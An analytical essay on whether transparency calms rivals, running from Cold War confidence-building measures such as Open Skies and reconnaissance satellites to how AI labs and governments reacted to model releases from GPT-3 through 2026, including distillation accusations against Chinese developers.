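The Open Skies Treaty, as published by the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, defines ground resolution as the smallest distance at which two neighbouring objects look separate. At 30 centimetres, an analyst can tell a tank from a lorry but learns little about what is inside the tank. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation points out that commercial satellites now offer 25-centimetre resolution. It adds that no state could use more than half of another's flight quota, so only two of the four flights over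 Spain could come from the same country.

The Congressional Research Service (2016) says the three-day notice gave the host time to suspend sensitive exercises. Stenger told Lindley that this did not defeat the treaty's purpose, because a state could cover a secret weapon in 72 hours but could not conceal a mass movement of troops or ships. He called the treaty "Open Skies not Open Spies". The notice period eased the trade-off between transparency and security that blocked inspections in Iraq.

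The flights were most useful to members with the least intelligence of their own. The United States could already photograph Russia from space, but most other members had no satellites and could not otherwise have seen much of their neighbours' territory. Russia also gained useful intelligence because its own satellites had declined, and Stenger said Russia took particular care to overfly Poland after that country turned towards the West. The inspecting state had its own people on the aircraft, so it could trust that nobody had altered the pictures.

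Members of the Open Skies Treaty flew more than 1,500 missions before the United States announced in May 2020 that it would leave. The Moscow Times (2020) reported that Secretary of State Mike Pompeo accused Russia of turning the treaty into "a tool of intimidation and threat" and of preventing American flights over Kaliningrad, a militarised Russian territory on the Baltic. Russia had limited flights there to 500 kilometres but had not banned them, and the United States had responded by restricting Russian flights over Hawaii. In 2019 Russia also refused a flight over a major military exercise, the kind of activity the treaty existed to reveal.

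An opinion article in Responsible Statecraft (2020) warned that leaving the Open Skies Treaty would damage the United States' security and its credibility with allies. The US withdrawal took effect on 22 November 2020. Russia then asked the remaining members to promise not to pass their images to the United States. It did not get the assurances it wanted and left in December 2021. Image sharing had made the treaty attractive to small countries, but after the United States left, it also gave Russia a reason to leave.

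Analysts disagree about whether the flights need to resume. The Fulcrum describes one group who think satellites have replaced them, and another who reply that letting a rival fly over your territory is a gesture that satellites can't replace. The second group has a point about Hungary and Romania, but it is harder to see how the gesture still mattered between the United States and Russia by 2020, when each was using the treaty to complain about the other.

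### Fewer attacks on countries with satellites

If confidence-building measures work because of the information they provide and not the gesture of sharing it, countries with their own reconnaissance satellites should also be safer. Bryan Early and Erik Gartzke tested this in a 2021 article in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, comparing records of satellite ownership with records of military disputes between states from 1950 to 2010. Other countries were significantly less likely to attack a satellite owner in a major dispute, even after Early and Gartzke accounted for national power, distance, alliances and existing rivalries.

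They attribute the result to the loss of surprise. An attacker that knows the other side will see its preparations expects a harder war, so it may try diplomacy instead. The owner also gets a benefit closer to reassurance. It can see that no attack is coming, so it has less need to plan a first strike. *Cold War in Space*, a history by Muszyński-Sulima (2023), argues that satellites ended the superpowers' early Cold War shortage of intelligence, as Corona did on the missile gap.

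The comparison has weaknesses. Few governments have owned such satellites, and the first were the two superpowers, which other states had many other reasons not to attack. Statistical controls for power and alliances may not remove all of that difference. Threatened countries have the most reason to buy a satellite, which would bias the comparison the other way, making satellites look less protective than they are. Commercial images became widely available only around 2000, so the data cover just a decade of them.

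As with the missile gap, the watching countries collected the information themselves. The result supports the claim that seeing a rival's forces makes a country safer, but not the claim that the country will believe what the rival chooses to reveal.

In January 2022, as Russian forces gathered on Ukraine's border, a Ukrainian reconnaissance satellite went into orbit. That same week, Gartzke and Early wrote in Good Authority that Russia could no longer surprise Ukraine with a large conventional invasion, and that the size of the force it would need might make President Vladimir Putin hesitate. They cautioned that satellites show what a government is doing but not why.

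Russia invaded the next month. Putin had openly used the possibility of an attack to make demands of NATO, so many observers thought he was bluffing. Writing later for 360info, Gartzke and Early conceded that even a generally effective deterrent sometimes fails. They credit satellites with speeding the international response and helping Ukraine find Russian columns. One war cannot overturn a sixty-year pattern, but it shows that accurate information about forces may reveal nothing about their purpose.

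### When more information helps, does nothing or does harm

Lindley studied five crises that the great powers of Europe managed together between 1814 and the mid-1830s, and four United Nations peacekeeping missions. For each, he asked whether an international body had increased what adversaries knew about one another, and what difference it had made.

The clearest success was in Cambodia, where the United Nations organised an election after more than twenty years of civil war. Some voters believed that the pencils in the polling booths contained radio beacons that would reveal their choices to satellites. UN radio broadcasts refuted the rumours, and about 90 per cent of voters took part. The fears were false and not deeply held, and few other news sources competed with the UN's.

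On the Golan Heights, between Israel and Syria, UN inspectors achieved little by comparison. Their procedures had gaps, and each army's intelligence service already knew roughly what the other army had. Lindley found no fears there for the inspectors to reduce. The two sides in Cyprus did have many fears. When one side worked on a fortification, the other wanted to know whether the work was a repair, which the rules allowed, or an improvement, which they did not. Lindley found the two sides so suspicious that the peacekeepers' reports might not calm them whatever the reports said.

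Openness has sometimes kept the peace by making a threat clear. On 3 January 1815, Austria, Britain and France signed a secret treaty against Russia and Prussia during a dispute over Poland and Saxony. The British foreign secretary, Viscount Castlereagh, revealed it to the Russian tsar the next day, and Russia then made Prussia back down. The disclosure did not make either side less afraid of the other, and a different tsar might have called their bluff.

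More information also made some of those early crises worse before the powers resolved them. In talks between Syria and Israel, the American mediator Henry Kissinger limited and delayed what each side heard from the other, and Lindley thinks this almost certainly helped prevent deadlock or worse. In some of Lindley's shorter studies of nuclear inspections, inspectors confirmed a fear or found that the truth was worse.

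Lindley is modestly optimistic about transparency. In his cases it was often moderately helpful and rarely harmful, but it calmed fears only when people were wrong about the danger and not so hostile that they would dismiss the correction. It calms fears in even fewer situations when the parties have strong intelligence services and newspapers of their own. A government worried about a foreign AI project would probably have both, so Cambodia is a poor guide to how it would react, and Cyprus may be a better one.

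### Openness between states already on better terms

Peacekeepers usually arrive after the fighting has stopped, as Lindley notes, so it is hard to tell how much of the later peace is due to them. Nearly all the evidence on confidence-building measures has the same problem. Governments tend to agree to openness when their relations are already improving, so the peace that follows an agreement may have other causes.

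The dates fit this explanation well. The Helsinki measures came during a thaw in the Cold War. The Stockholm talks opened in January 1984, but Moscow accepted inspections without a right of refusal only after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power. According to a review of Peter Jones's book *Open Skies* (2014), the negotiations took place while the Soviet Union and its alliance were falling apart. Lindley adds that Russia delayed ratifying the treaty for years, partly to keep foreign aircraft from flying overhead during the fighting in Chechnya and to hide how far its forces had collapsed.

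Openness also tends to disappear when it would be most useful. Russia left the Open Skies Treaty about two months before it invaded Ukraine. In February 2022, Ukraine used the Vienna Document to ask Russia to explain its troop movements, and Russia did not answer. The League of Nations published yearbooks of its members' armaments until the summer of 1940, when the German army was already overrunning France, according to World Politics Review's *The Decline of Security Transparency Is Making the World Less Safe*.

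The Hungarian–Romanian flights are a partial exception. Romania made its offer only four months after the violence in Tirgu Mures, when relations were bad. But both governments already wanted to ease tensions and to convince foreigners that the region was safe for investment. The flights may have helped ease tensions without being the reason they eased.

The measures may still be useful. If a state that has signed an agreement refuses an inspection, it attracts attention, and Lindley counts this as a real benefit because the refusal is itself a warning. Ukraine got such a warning in 2022 but no longer needed it, because the troops were already in plain view. A country without access to satellite pictures might have needed it.

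### A true declaration that Moscow doubted

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, destroy its stocks and limit its research to defence. The declaration was true. In 1972 the United States, the Soviet Union and other countries signed a convention that banned the weapons but did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union then greatly expanded its secret programme, much of it through a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat.

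Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat scientist who moved to the United States in 1992, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon and assumed the Americans had merely hidden their programme better. Alibek joined only in the mid-1970s, so his account is good evidence of what people inside the programme thought but weaker evidence of why Soviet leaders had decided to expand it.

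American deception may have encouraged Soviet doubts. The former diplomat Raymond Garthoff has argued that American counterintelligence used double agents to feed Moscow false reports of secret biological weapons work. If he is right, one part of the government was undermining a truthful statement by another.

Disbelief may also have been a convenient excuse. Soviet biologists wanted money for modern molecular biology, and a military programme was a good way to get it. Even if a cynical leader believed Nixon, he had a reason to go ahead, because a secret arsenal would be more valuable if the other side had none. The American renunciation could therefore have failed to restrain the Soviet Union whether or not anyone in Moscow believed it.

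Even so, the case shows how hard it is to prove that something small does not exist. The United States could show visitors its converted laboratories, but it could not prove that there were no others. Vaccine research also uses many of the same organisms and skills as weapons research.

### What could carry over to AI

Missile launchers, tank divisions and large data centres are big, fixed or slow to move, and hard to hide from a camera. A government could estimate a rival's computing power by counting its data centres and measuring their electricity supply. But it would not know from this whether the computers were serving customers or training a new model, or how capable that model was.

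Stenger's defence of the 72-hour notice also fails for software. Nobody can hide an army in three days, but a developer could pause a training run and copy a model to another site in much less time. Inspectors would have to arrive unannounced or keep permanent equipment inside the data centre, and both would expose more of the developer's other work. Inspections of biological laboratories face similar problems.

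It is easier to imagine a Helsinki-style rule under which developers or governments could announce any training run above a set amount of computing power some weeks ahead. Like the planners of Zapad, they would be tempted to stay just under the limit or to split one run into several. The threshold would also become outdated much faster than a limit of 13,000 troops, because better methods would let the same computing power produce a more capable model each year.

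Published proposals mostly avoid these problems by recommending more modest measures. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, the proceedings of a 2023 workshop edited by Sarah Shoker, Andrew Reddie and colleagues, lists crisis hotlines, shared reports of incidents, published documentation of models, labels that show where content came from, joint testing and exercises, and shared datasets and evaluations. *AI and International Stability* (2021), by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, proposed measures for military AI, including an agreement on handling incidents involving autonomous vehicles and ships.

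A hotline can stop an accident from looking like an attack without either side revealing what its models can do. Governments can therefore accept one easily, but a worried government cannot use it to learn how far ahead its rival is. Published documentation does address that question, but it is the kind of statement the Soviets disbelieved in 1969. Of the measures Shoker and her colleagues list, joint testing is the most promising for reassurance because each side would see the results for itself, though it would cover only the models that the other side brought to the test.

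## How rivals responded to AI releases, from GPT-3 to 2026

There is little history of joint testing by rival states, but AI developers have for years shown rivals what their models can do by releasing them. Economists measure the response to news with an event study, which compares what people did shortly before and after a known date. This works best when the news is a surprise and nothing else happens at the same time. Major AI releases rarely meet either condition, so judging their effect on rivals depends heavily on what those rivals had already built or planned.

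### GPT-3 and the laboratories that could have built it

In May 2020 OpenAI published a paper on GPT-3, a language model much larger than earlier ones. Ben Cottier's *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, nine case studies published by Rethink Priorities in 2022, traces how other groups obtained similar models. DeepMind, a London laboratory owned by Google's parent company, produced a better model, Gopher, in December 2020, seven months after the GPT-3 paper.

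DeepMind said nothing about Gopher for another year, apparently in part to delay wide access to a powerful model. A count of public responses to GPT-3 in mid-2021 would therefore have missed Gopher, the most important one. The first successful deliberate attempt to copy GPT-3 was Meta's OPT-175B, which came 23 months after GPT-3. Approved researchers could download it from May 2022.

Cottier ranks publicity about GPT-3's capabilities as the biggest factor that sped up the development of similar models, ahead of donated computing power and free software. He also finds that a lack of computing power held developers back most. Both can be true because they apply to different rivals. DeepMind and Google already had the computers, data and engineers, but did not know how useful such a model would be or how predictably making models larger would improve them.

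EleutherAI, an independent research collective, set out to copy GPT-3 but could not get enough chips, so it built a much smaller model. Cottier is 85 per cent confident that, in the two years after the GPT-3 paper, only companies with more than $10 million and a focus on machine learning built comparable models, sometimes in partnership with a university or a state body.

His best guess is that GPT-3 sped up DeepMind's and Google's work on larger language models by six months, with a 90 per cent range of 1 to 18 months. Geoffrey Irving, a senior author of the Gopher paper, told him that GPT-3 had given DeepMind an organisational push. A former Google engineer said that GPT-3 was impressive engineering but not surprising. DeepMind seems to have been developing Gopher's predecessors before GPT-3 appeared, so GPT-3 probably sped up an existing project.

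Cottier's six-month estimate is a rare attempt to quantify how much disclosure accelerates rivals, but it rests on a few conversations and on trends in computing power. Cottier admits that he knew almost nothing about what either laboratory had been planning. He also could not separate the effect of the paper from the effect of the excitement that followed it.

OpenAI wrote the GPT-3 paper in a deliberately dull style and published it in May without its usual blog post. For six weeks, Google searches for GPT-3 stayed at 1 or 2 per cent of their eventual peak. They rose sharply in mid-July, when people with early access began posting examples on Twitter, including working computer code written by GPT-3. Specialists could have understood the same abilities from the paper in May, but most other people needed a demonstration.

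GPT-3 would have become easier for rivals to match regardless of what OpenAI disclosed. Cottier estimates that GPT-3's final training run cost about $12 million and that the run for OPT-175B, two years later, cost $1.7 million. Newer chips, up to six times as efficient, explain a large part of the saving. Published methods and free software also lowered the cost, but much of that software came from companies other than OpenAI.

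### ChatGPT and the demand for chatbots

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Its rivals already knew roughly what such a model could do, because OpenAI had been selling developers access to models from the same family since March. In December, Grant and Metz reported in The New York Times that Google had built a chatbot, LaMDA, that could rival ChatGPT. LaMDA was fluent enough that a Google engineer had wrongly claimed that summer that it was sentient.

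Google's managers nevertheless declared a "code red" within weeks. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, redirected numerous groups, and teams from research, Trust and Safety and other departments switched to developing and releasing AI products before a conference in May. Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023 and opened it to the public on 21 March. According to The Decoder, the company also planned more than 20 AI products that year and wanted to add generative AI within months to every service with over a billion users.

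Google mainly learned from ChatGPT how many people wanted a chatbot. According to MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here's where it came from* (2023), ChatGPT reached an estimated 100 million users in January 2023, two months after its launch. Its success also surprised OpenAI and Microsoft, so nobody could have disclosed this demand in advance.

Google had good reasons to wait until then. Chatbots mix fact with fiction and can produce toxic language. Their direct answers also give people less reason to click on the advertisements that brought in more than 80 per cent of the company's revenue. Google did not declare a code red over the models OpenAI sold in the spring of 2022, but it did over ChatGPT, a free chatbot built on similar technology. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI had also trained ChatGPT to hold a conversation, but Google's response seems to have changed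 far more than the capability did.

Under the race models, Google's move of Trust and Safety staff would be a worrying sign, since a company in a hurry took people from the department that handles harmful content. But some of those staff may have been working on the safety of the new products. The reports establish that Google released products sooner, but they are weaker evidence that its underlying research sped up.

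OpenAI also gained money from its own success. Microsoft agreed to a $10 billion deal with OpenAI and began building the company's technology into Office and the Bing search engine. A popular release can therefore speed up the leader as well as its rivals, and the gap between them grows if the leader speeds up more.

Three years later Google caused a similar alarm at OpenAI. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had declared his own "code red" in a memo as Google's Gemini models gained ground. He said that a new reasoning model, due the following week, beat Gemini 3 in internal tests, but that ChatGPT still needed major improvements. Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November and OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress.

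OpenAI could not have developed a leading model from scratch in the 23 days between the releases of Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2, so it must have begun GPT-5.2 earlier. Gemini 3 may still have affected when OpenAI released the model and what its staff worked on next. Fortune adds that OpenAI was spending heavily, hoped to raise another $100 billion and had to satisfy investors, so it could not slow down, regardless of what Google did.

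### Beijing's first response was to restrict chatbots

Baidu, China's largest search company, presented its chatbot, Ernie Bot, on 16 March 2023, five days before Google opened Bard to the public. Baidu had been building its Ernie language models since 2019, so, like Google, it already had much of the technology and hurried to turn it into a similar product.

The Chinese government reacted differently. *The AI Cold War That Will Redefine Everything*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted in the Hindustan Times, says its leaders found ChatGPT's potential to influence ideas both enticing and terrifying. Within months, China restricted deepfakes and introduced rules censoring what people could type into generative AI models and what the models could produce. At one point, each company had to prepare as many as 70,000 questions to test whether a model's answers were safe before releasing it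 to the public.

The Chinese government began pressing companies to develop AI faster only in the spring of 2024, more than a year after ChatGPT's launch. In one month, ten government agencies called one leading AI company to urge it to work on Chinese models. Regulators simplified their approval process, and more than a dozen local governments offered researchers subsidised computing power.

By then, American models had improved, many Chinese companies were relying on Meta's free Llama models, and Chinese executives had lobbied for looser rules. The United States had also tightened its export controls on advanced chips in late 2023, which convinced Chinese officials that developers needed more support. ChatGPT probably helped make AI a priority, but a campaign that began 16 months later is hard to attribute to that one release.

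### Reasoning models

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained to work through a long series of steps before answering. It published charts showing that o1 solved more mathematics problems when OpenAI trained it for longer and when it had more time to think. Rivals could learn from the charts that the approach worked and would improve with more computing power. However, OpenAI hid the model's full reasoning, citing competitive advantage among other factors.

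DeepSeek, a Chinese company financed largely through founder Liang Wenfeng's hedge fund, released a preview of its own reasoning model ten weeks later. Alibaba followed within days, and Google in December. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released the finished model, R1, with a paper explaining how the company had trained it. The Wall Street Journal reported that R1 nearly matched OpenAI's top model at a fraction of the cost.

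The short intervals suggest that a developer gains only a few months by hiding its method after showing that the method works. But by September, DeepSeek had already introduced the reinforcement-learning technique it would use for R1, in a February 2024 paper on training models for mathematical reasoning. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for good answers so that it learns to produce more of them.

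DeepSeek might have built a reasoning model without o1, though perhaps later or on a smaller scale. Its R1 paper credited o1 as the first model to improve by reasoning at greater length. A company with few chips has to choose its experiments carefully, so knowing that a competitor's long training runs had worked probably helped DeepSeek considerably. Estimating how many months this saved would require DeepSeek's internal plans from the summer of 2024.

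### The American reaction to DeepSeek

DeepSeek, a Chinese company trailing its American rivals, alarmed the United States when it released R1, and American commentators called the release a "Sputnik moment". But many of the American decisions that people associate with R1 came before the alarm, or so soon after the release that companies must have been preparing them already.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
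|---|---|
| 3 January | Microsoft announces about $80 billion for AI data centres in its financial year |
| 20 January | DeepSeek releases R1; President Donald Trump revokes his predecessor's order on AI safety |
| 21 January | OpenAI and its partners announce Stargate, a plan to invest $500 billion in data centres over four years |
| 24 January | Meta plans capital spending of $60–65 billion for the year |
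| 27 January | Shares in the chipmaker Nvidia fall by 17 per cent; Trump calls R1 a "wake-up call" |
| 31 January | OpenAI releases o3-mini, a small reasoning model |
| 4 February | Google's parent, Alphabet, plans capital spending of about $75 billion for the year |
| April | The American government restricts sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China |

Investors at first thought R1, a good model trained cheaply, meant that developers might need to buy fewer chips, so they sold Nvidia shares. The large American companies did not cut their budgets. Four of them now plan to spend a total of $650 billion in 2026, according to *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan's (2026) testimony to a US House committee. That is far more than they planned in early 2025, and R1 may have contributed to the increase. But Microsoft and Meta had announced very large budgets before Nvidia's shares fell.

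Altman responded to R1 by promising to bring some releases forward. The first to appear, o3-mini, came out on the schedule OpenAI had already announced in December. OpenAI's policy on openness changed more clearly than its release schedule. A week after releasing o3-mini, it began showing users a fuller version of the model's reasoning, as DeepSeek already did. Altman also said that OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history about open models, and in August the company released two that anyone could download. Competition from a more open rival seems to have led OpenAI to disclose more.

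The effect of R1 on American policy is harder to isolate. At a summit in Paris three weeks after the release, Vice President JD Vance said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. But Trump had revoked the safety order on the day DeepSeek released R1, before the model could have influenced him. The restrictions on the H20 are more likely to have been a response to R1, though they too continued a tightening of chip controls that began in 2022.

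The clearest official reaction came from China. Its leaders were "seemingly surprised by their developers' success" and responded with new confidence, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank. Premier Li Qiang told officials that China finally had a model to be proud of. A month after the release, President Xi Jinping met Liang and other executives and told them to concentrate on AI, and government support for the industry grew. Beijing took the news that the gap was smaller than it had feared as a reason to invest more, even though it now had less reason to hurry.

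JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* observes that neither government usually has a reason to disclose its progress or difficulties, so the state of the competition stays hidden until a development exposes it. R1 showed that the gap was much narrower than many Americans had assumed, and disclosure does not reassure people when the truth is worse than they expected.

### Mythos and Kimi K3

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave only selected organisations access to it, mainly because of its ability to find and exploit software flaws. Outsiders therefore learned that the capability existed but could not use the model. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 the same month. According to the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), the two models showed some of the largest jumps in cyber capability since its testing began and prompted international warnings to act.

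Those warnings are a documented, defensive government response. They urged people to prepare for better cyberattacks and did not urge laboratories to build a rival to Mythos. OpenAI probably did not build GPT-5.5 in response to Anthropic's announcement either, because a few weeks is too short to train such a model. The two companies more likely reached a similar level independently.

AISI also measured how quickly open-weight models, which anyone can download, were catching up in cyber capability. The best it had tested was GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from June 2026. It performed about as well on narrow tasks as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February 2026, and about as well on longer simulated attacks as Opus 4.5 from November 2025. It was therefore 4 to 7 months behind, compared with 6 to 10 months for earlier open-weight models.

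If the same lag held for Mythos and GPT-5.5, open models would have matched their cyber skills between August and November 2026. For GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September, they would do so between January and April 2027. If open models took noticeably longer to match Mythos, that would be some evidence that restricted access slows rivals, though they might also be waiting for chips.

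The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, on 16 July 2026. Alibaba previewed a 2.4-trillion-parameter model, Qwen 3.8, three days later, according to the investor Tomasz Tunguz. Alibaba must have started training Qwen 3.8 before Kimi K3 came out, because a model of that size takes longer than three days to train. The two companies may have timed their announcements to China's main AI conference, where Xi presented the country as a benefactor of open-source AI.

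Analysts told Semafor that K3 narrowed the American lead, showed the limits of chip controls and cast doubt on American technology companies' enormous spending. A Bloomberg columnist thought K3 could be a "gift" to American AI companies, which could use it to argue against regulation. These opinions are much weaker evidence than a changed budget or a memo like Altman's. The columnist's suggestion is still plausible, because a company that already wants less regulation can cite a rival's release even if the release doesn't worry it.

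### How far behind open models are

Epoch AI has measured how far open-weight models lag behind the best models of any kind, using a single score that combines results from many public tests across different kinds of task. For each day, it takes the best open-weight model available and finds the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. It found that the lag averaged three months between January 2023 and October 2025. Between 1 January and 28 May 2026, the average was four months, or 8 points on its scale, which is about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

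"Not significantly better" is a generous standard, because an open model passes if it beats the earlier leader in at least 5 per cent of simulations that allow for errors in the scores. If Epoch instead requires the open model to have a higher estimated score, the lag for 2026 rises from four months to six. For example, GPT-5 scored 150.0 in August 2025, and the open model Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 eight and a half months later.

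The true lag may be longer still. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more aggressively for the public ones. Epoch also cannot score unreleased models, so when Anthropic has a better model in reserve, open models are further behind Anthropic than a comparison with its products shows.

It is not clear whether open models are catching up. Epoch found a slightly wider gap in 2026, while AISI found a narrower one in cyber capability. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, look at paid work and say that nobody used R1 for anything economically valuable. They think GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's rapid revenue growth. If they are right, K3 was a more serious competitor than R1, even though R1 caused more alarm.

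The three-month average is evidence against the version of the acceleration argument in which rivals depend on leading developers to publish their methods. American developers published much less about their methods after 2022. OpenAI, for example, did not reveal GPT-4's size or how it had trained the model. If rivals had depended on such details, open models should have fallen steadily further behind, but they stayed fairly close. Developers of open models could still learn from research papers, new employees, using the products, and distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs.

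However, the lag does not show that releases speed rivals up. The lag between two developers who knew nothing of each other's work would also stay constant if both were adding chips and improving their methods at the same rate.

### Knowledge or chips

A disclosure can give a rival knowledge but not chips, so its effect depends on which the rival lacks. Chan reports that Chinese laboratories, particularly the start-ups, are short of computing power because of American export controls and limited capital. Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year. The four American companies plan to spend an average of more than $160 billion each in 2026, about nine times as much.

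An announcement by OpenAI cannot quickly close a gap of that size. But it can lead a laboratory with few chips to use them differently, as o1 may have led DeepSeek to do. News that an approach has failed is some of the most useful information for such a rival, which can then avoid wasting chips on it. Developers rarely announce their failures, so product launches give rivals little of this information.

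According to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, industry constraints and Beijing's policy focus have led Chinese developers to race "along other axes of progress". Chan's testimony describes three: efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical machines. To save computing power, Chinese laboratories design models that activate only some of their parameters for each piece of text. They also give models away so that developers around the world will build on them. In robotics, Unitree produced more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Chan says Chinese policymakers are not aiming for artificial general intelligence, although companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about it.

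If he is right, news of a more capable American model should affect Beijing less than it would in a simple two-sided race, because a ministry that wants AI in its factories does not need to match every American score. The argument fits Chinese policy better than it fits the behavior of the leading laboratories. A more efficient model can do more with the same chips, so efficiency also helps laboratories compete on capability. Three months after Chan testified, Moonshot released K3, which one expert on Chinese AI called an attempt to shed the image of Chinese models as a cheap alternative.

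Beijing's largest effort has been in semiconductors, and Chan attributes its urgency to American restrictions, including the export controls of October 2022 and 2023. The first of those came almost eight weeks before ChatGPT's release. Chinese chips made up nearly 41 per cent of the country's AI chip market in 2025, whereas Nvidia had held at least 90 per cent before 2023. China had wanted its own chip industry for decades, but the controls seem to have sped up the Chinese state's efforts more than any model release has.

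A disclosure is most likely to accelerate a rival that has plenty of computing power but doubts about how to use it. Google and DeepMind were in that position in 2020, and Google had similar doubts about chatbots in 2022. Most companies with enough chips to compete are already training large models, so they have less to learn from another impressive release about whether to try. A government that controls a lot of computing power but has not yet decided how to use it might react much more strongly.

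## Theft and copying of disclosed AI capabilities

A rival with enough chips but too little knowledge can get that knowledge from the leader in three ways. It can steal unpublished methods or the model's weights (the numbers that training produces, which anyone with suitable computers could use to run the model). It can question the leader's model and train its own model on the answers, which is called distillation. Or it can read the leader's published research and repeat the work.

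Disclosure helps each of these rivals differently. An announcement may give a thief a reason to steal, or show which company to steal from, but the thief still has to get past that company's security. A distiller trains its own model on the leading model's answers, which it can get from a public release but not from a published test score. An honest imitator can work directly from published research, as Meta did with the GPT-3 paper.

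By this reasoning, METR's report on Anthropic could make a rival, such as a foreign intelligence service, want to steal Anthropic's unreleased models. It didn't give rivals a way to copy them, because it included neither the models' weights nor any of their answers.

### How distillation works

Suppose a developer wants its model to write better software. It sends 100,000 programming problems to a stronger model, collects the answers, throws out any code that fails when it runs, and trains its own model to reproduce the rest. Its model then gets better at similar problems it has never seen. The developer can also use the stronger model to remove errors from its training data or to grade its own model's attempts, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington.

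The copier acquires only the abilities it asks about. It doesn't get the weights or the chips, and it needs a fairly good model of its own to start from. Many American developers also hide their models' full reasoning, which would be especially useful for training. The copy may also lack the original model's safeguards, as Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) warns. If the copier collects only answers about programming, for example, its training data won't include examples of the stronger model refusing to help with a weapon.

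A developer that relies on copying also stays behind the leader, because the stronger model has to exist before it can be copied. CNAS expects distillation to make China "an even faster follower". It adds that once one Chinese developer has copied an ability, others can distil it from that developer's model.

Nobody has measured how much a leading Chinese model gains from distillation. The obvious test is to train the same model with and without the distilled data, but outsiders have neither the model nor the data, and CNAS estimates that such runs cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Chinese models come closer to American ones on coding tests than on abstract puzzles. Distillation could explain this, since coding skill may be easier to extract, but Chinese developers may also have used their limited chips to train the skills that customers pay for.

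### What American developers report

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to distil its Claude models. In a letter to two American senators in June it accused a fourth, Alibaba, of using almost 25,000 more, according to iTnews' *Anthropic alleges Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Abilities that Anthropic says it targeted |
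|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, using tools, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, using tools |
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | Software engineering, reasoning, long tasks |

Google has reported one campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at its models' reasoning, without naming the company behind it. OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of distillation.

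It is hard to tell from these counts how much anyone gained. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, estimates that the first three companies' exchanges came to between 150 and 400 billion tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes. CNAS compares this with the 6.4 billion tokens that DeepSeek is thought to have used in one stage of training R1, and says that even a third of the total would be orders of magnitude larger. A third would actually be about 8 to 21 times larger, and DeepSeek accounted for less than 1 per cent of the exchanges. If its exchanges were of average length, it collected roughly 1.4 to 3.6 billion tokens from Claude, less than the R1 dataset. It may have collected much more from Claude without Anthropic detecting it, or from other companies' models.

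CNAS also argues that distillation must be benefiting these companies, because otherwise they would be making "a remarkable strategic error". That follows only if distillation is expensive. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, 400 billion tokens would cost $4 million, which a company spending hundreds of millions on training might pay for a small improvement. Better evidence comes from people with no reason to exaggerate. Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University in Shanghai, has said that Chinese AI companies "must break free from their reliance on shortcuts", and a former ByteDance engineer appeared to confirm in an interview that distillation is widespread.

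Anthropic has a reason to exaggerate. It supports American controls on chip exports, and it argues that people wrongly take Chinese progress as proof that the controls have failed, when much of that progress depends on copying. Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba* reports that Anthropic's June letter asked Congress to close loopholes in the controls and penalise Chinese laboratories. I would trust Anthropic's count of exchanges, which it can take from its own records, more than its view of how much they contributed.

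### The official accusations of 2026

On 23 April 2026 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy, signed a memo accusing foreign entities "principally based in China" of deliberate, industrial-scale distillation. He promised to work with American companies to identify it, according to PBS News' *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* (2026). According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, Kratsios also wrote that the resulting products could appear to match American ones on select benchmarks at a fraction of the cost. A copy that matches only on select benchmarks may be weaker than its scores suggest.

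In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (8 September 2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens since at least late 2024, and said the Chinese government probably knew. They called distillation the core of these companies' AI development, citing its scale and sophistication as evidence. Scale shows how hard a company tried to copy, but a developer could collect billions of tokens and still owe most of its progress to its own research.

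Some of the dates in the advisory are also hard to reconcile. The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled a dozen American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but their list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out later. When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, the only models on the list that existed were from the GPT-4 family. DeepSeek later updated R1 and V3, so the agencies may have been describing the updates. In that case, the list would explain little about the original R1, the model that alarmed Washington. The list also omits o1, which DeepSeek credited in its paper.

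The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI had released for anyone to download. Copying from that model didn't require a fraudulent account, so the agencies seem to have mixed ordinary use with prohibited use.

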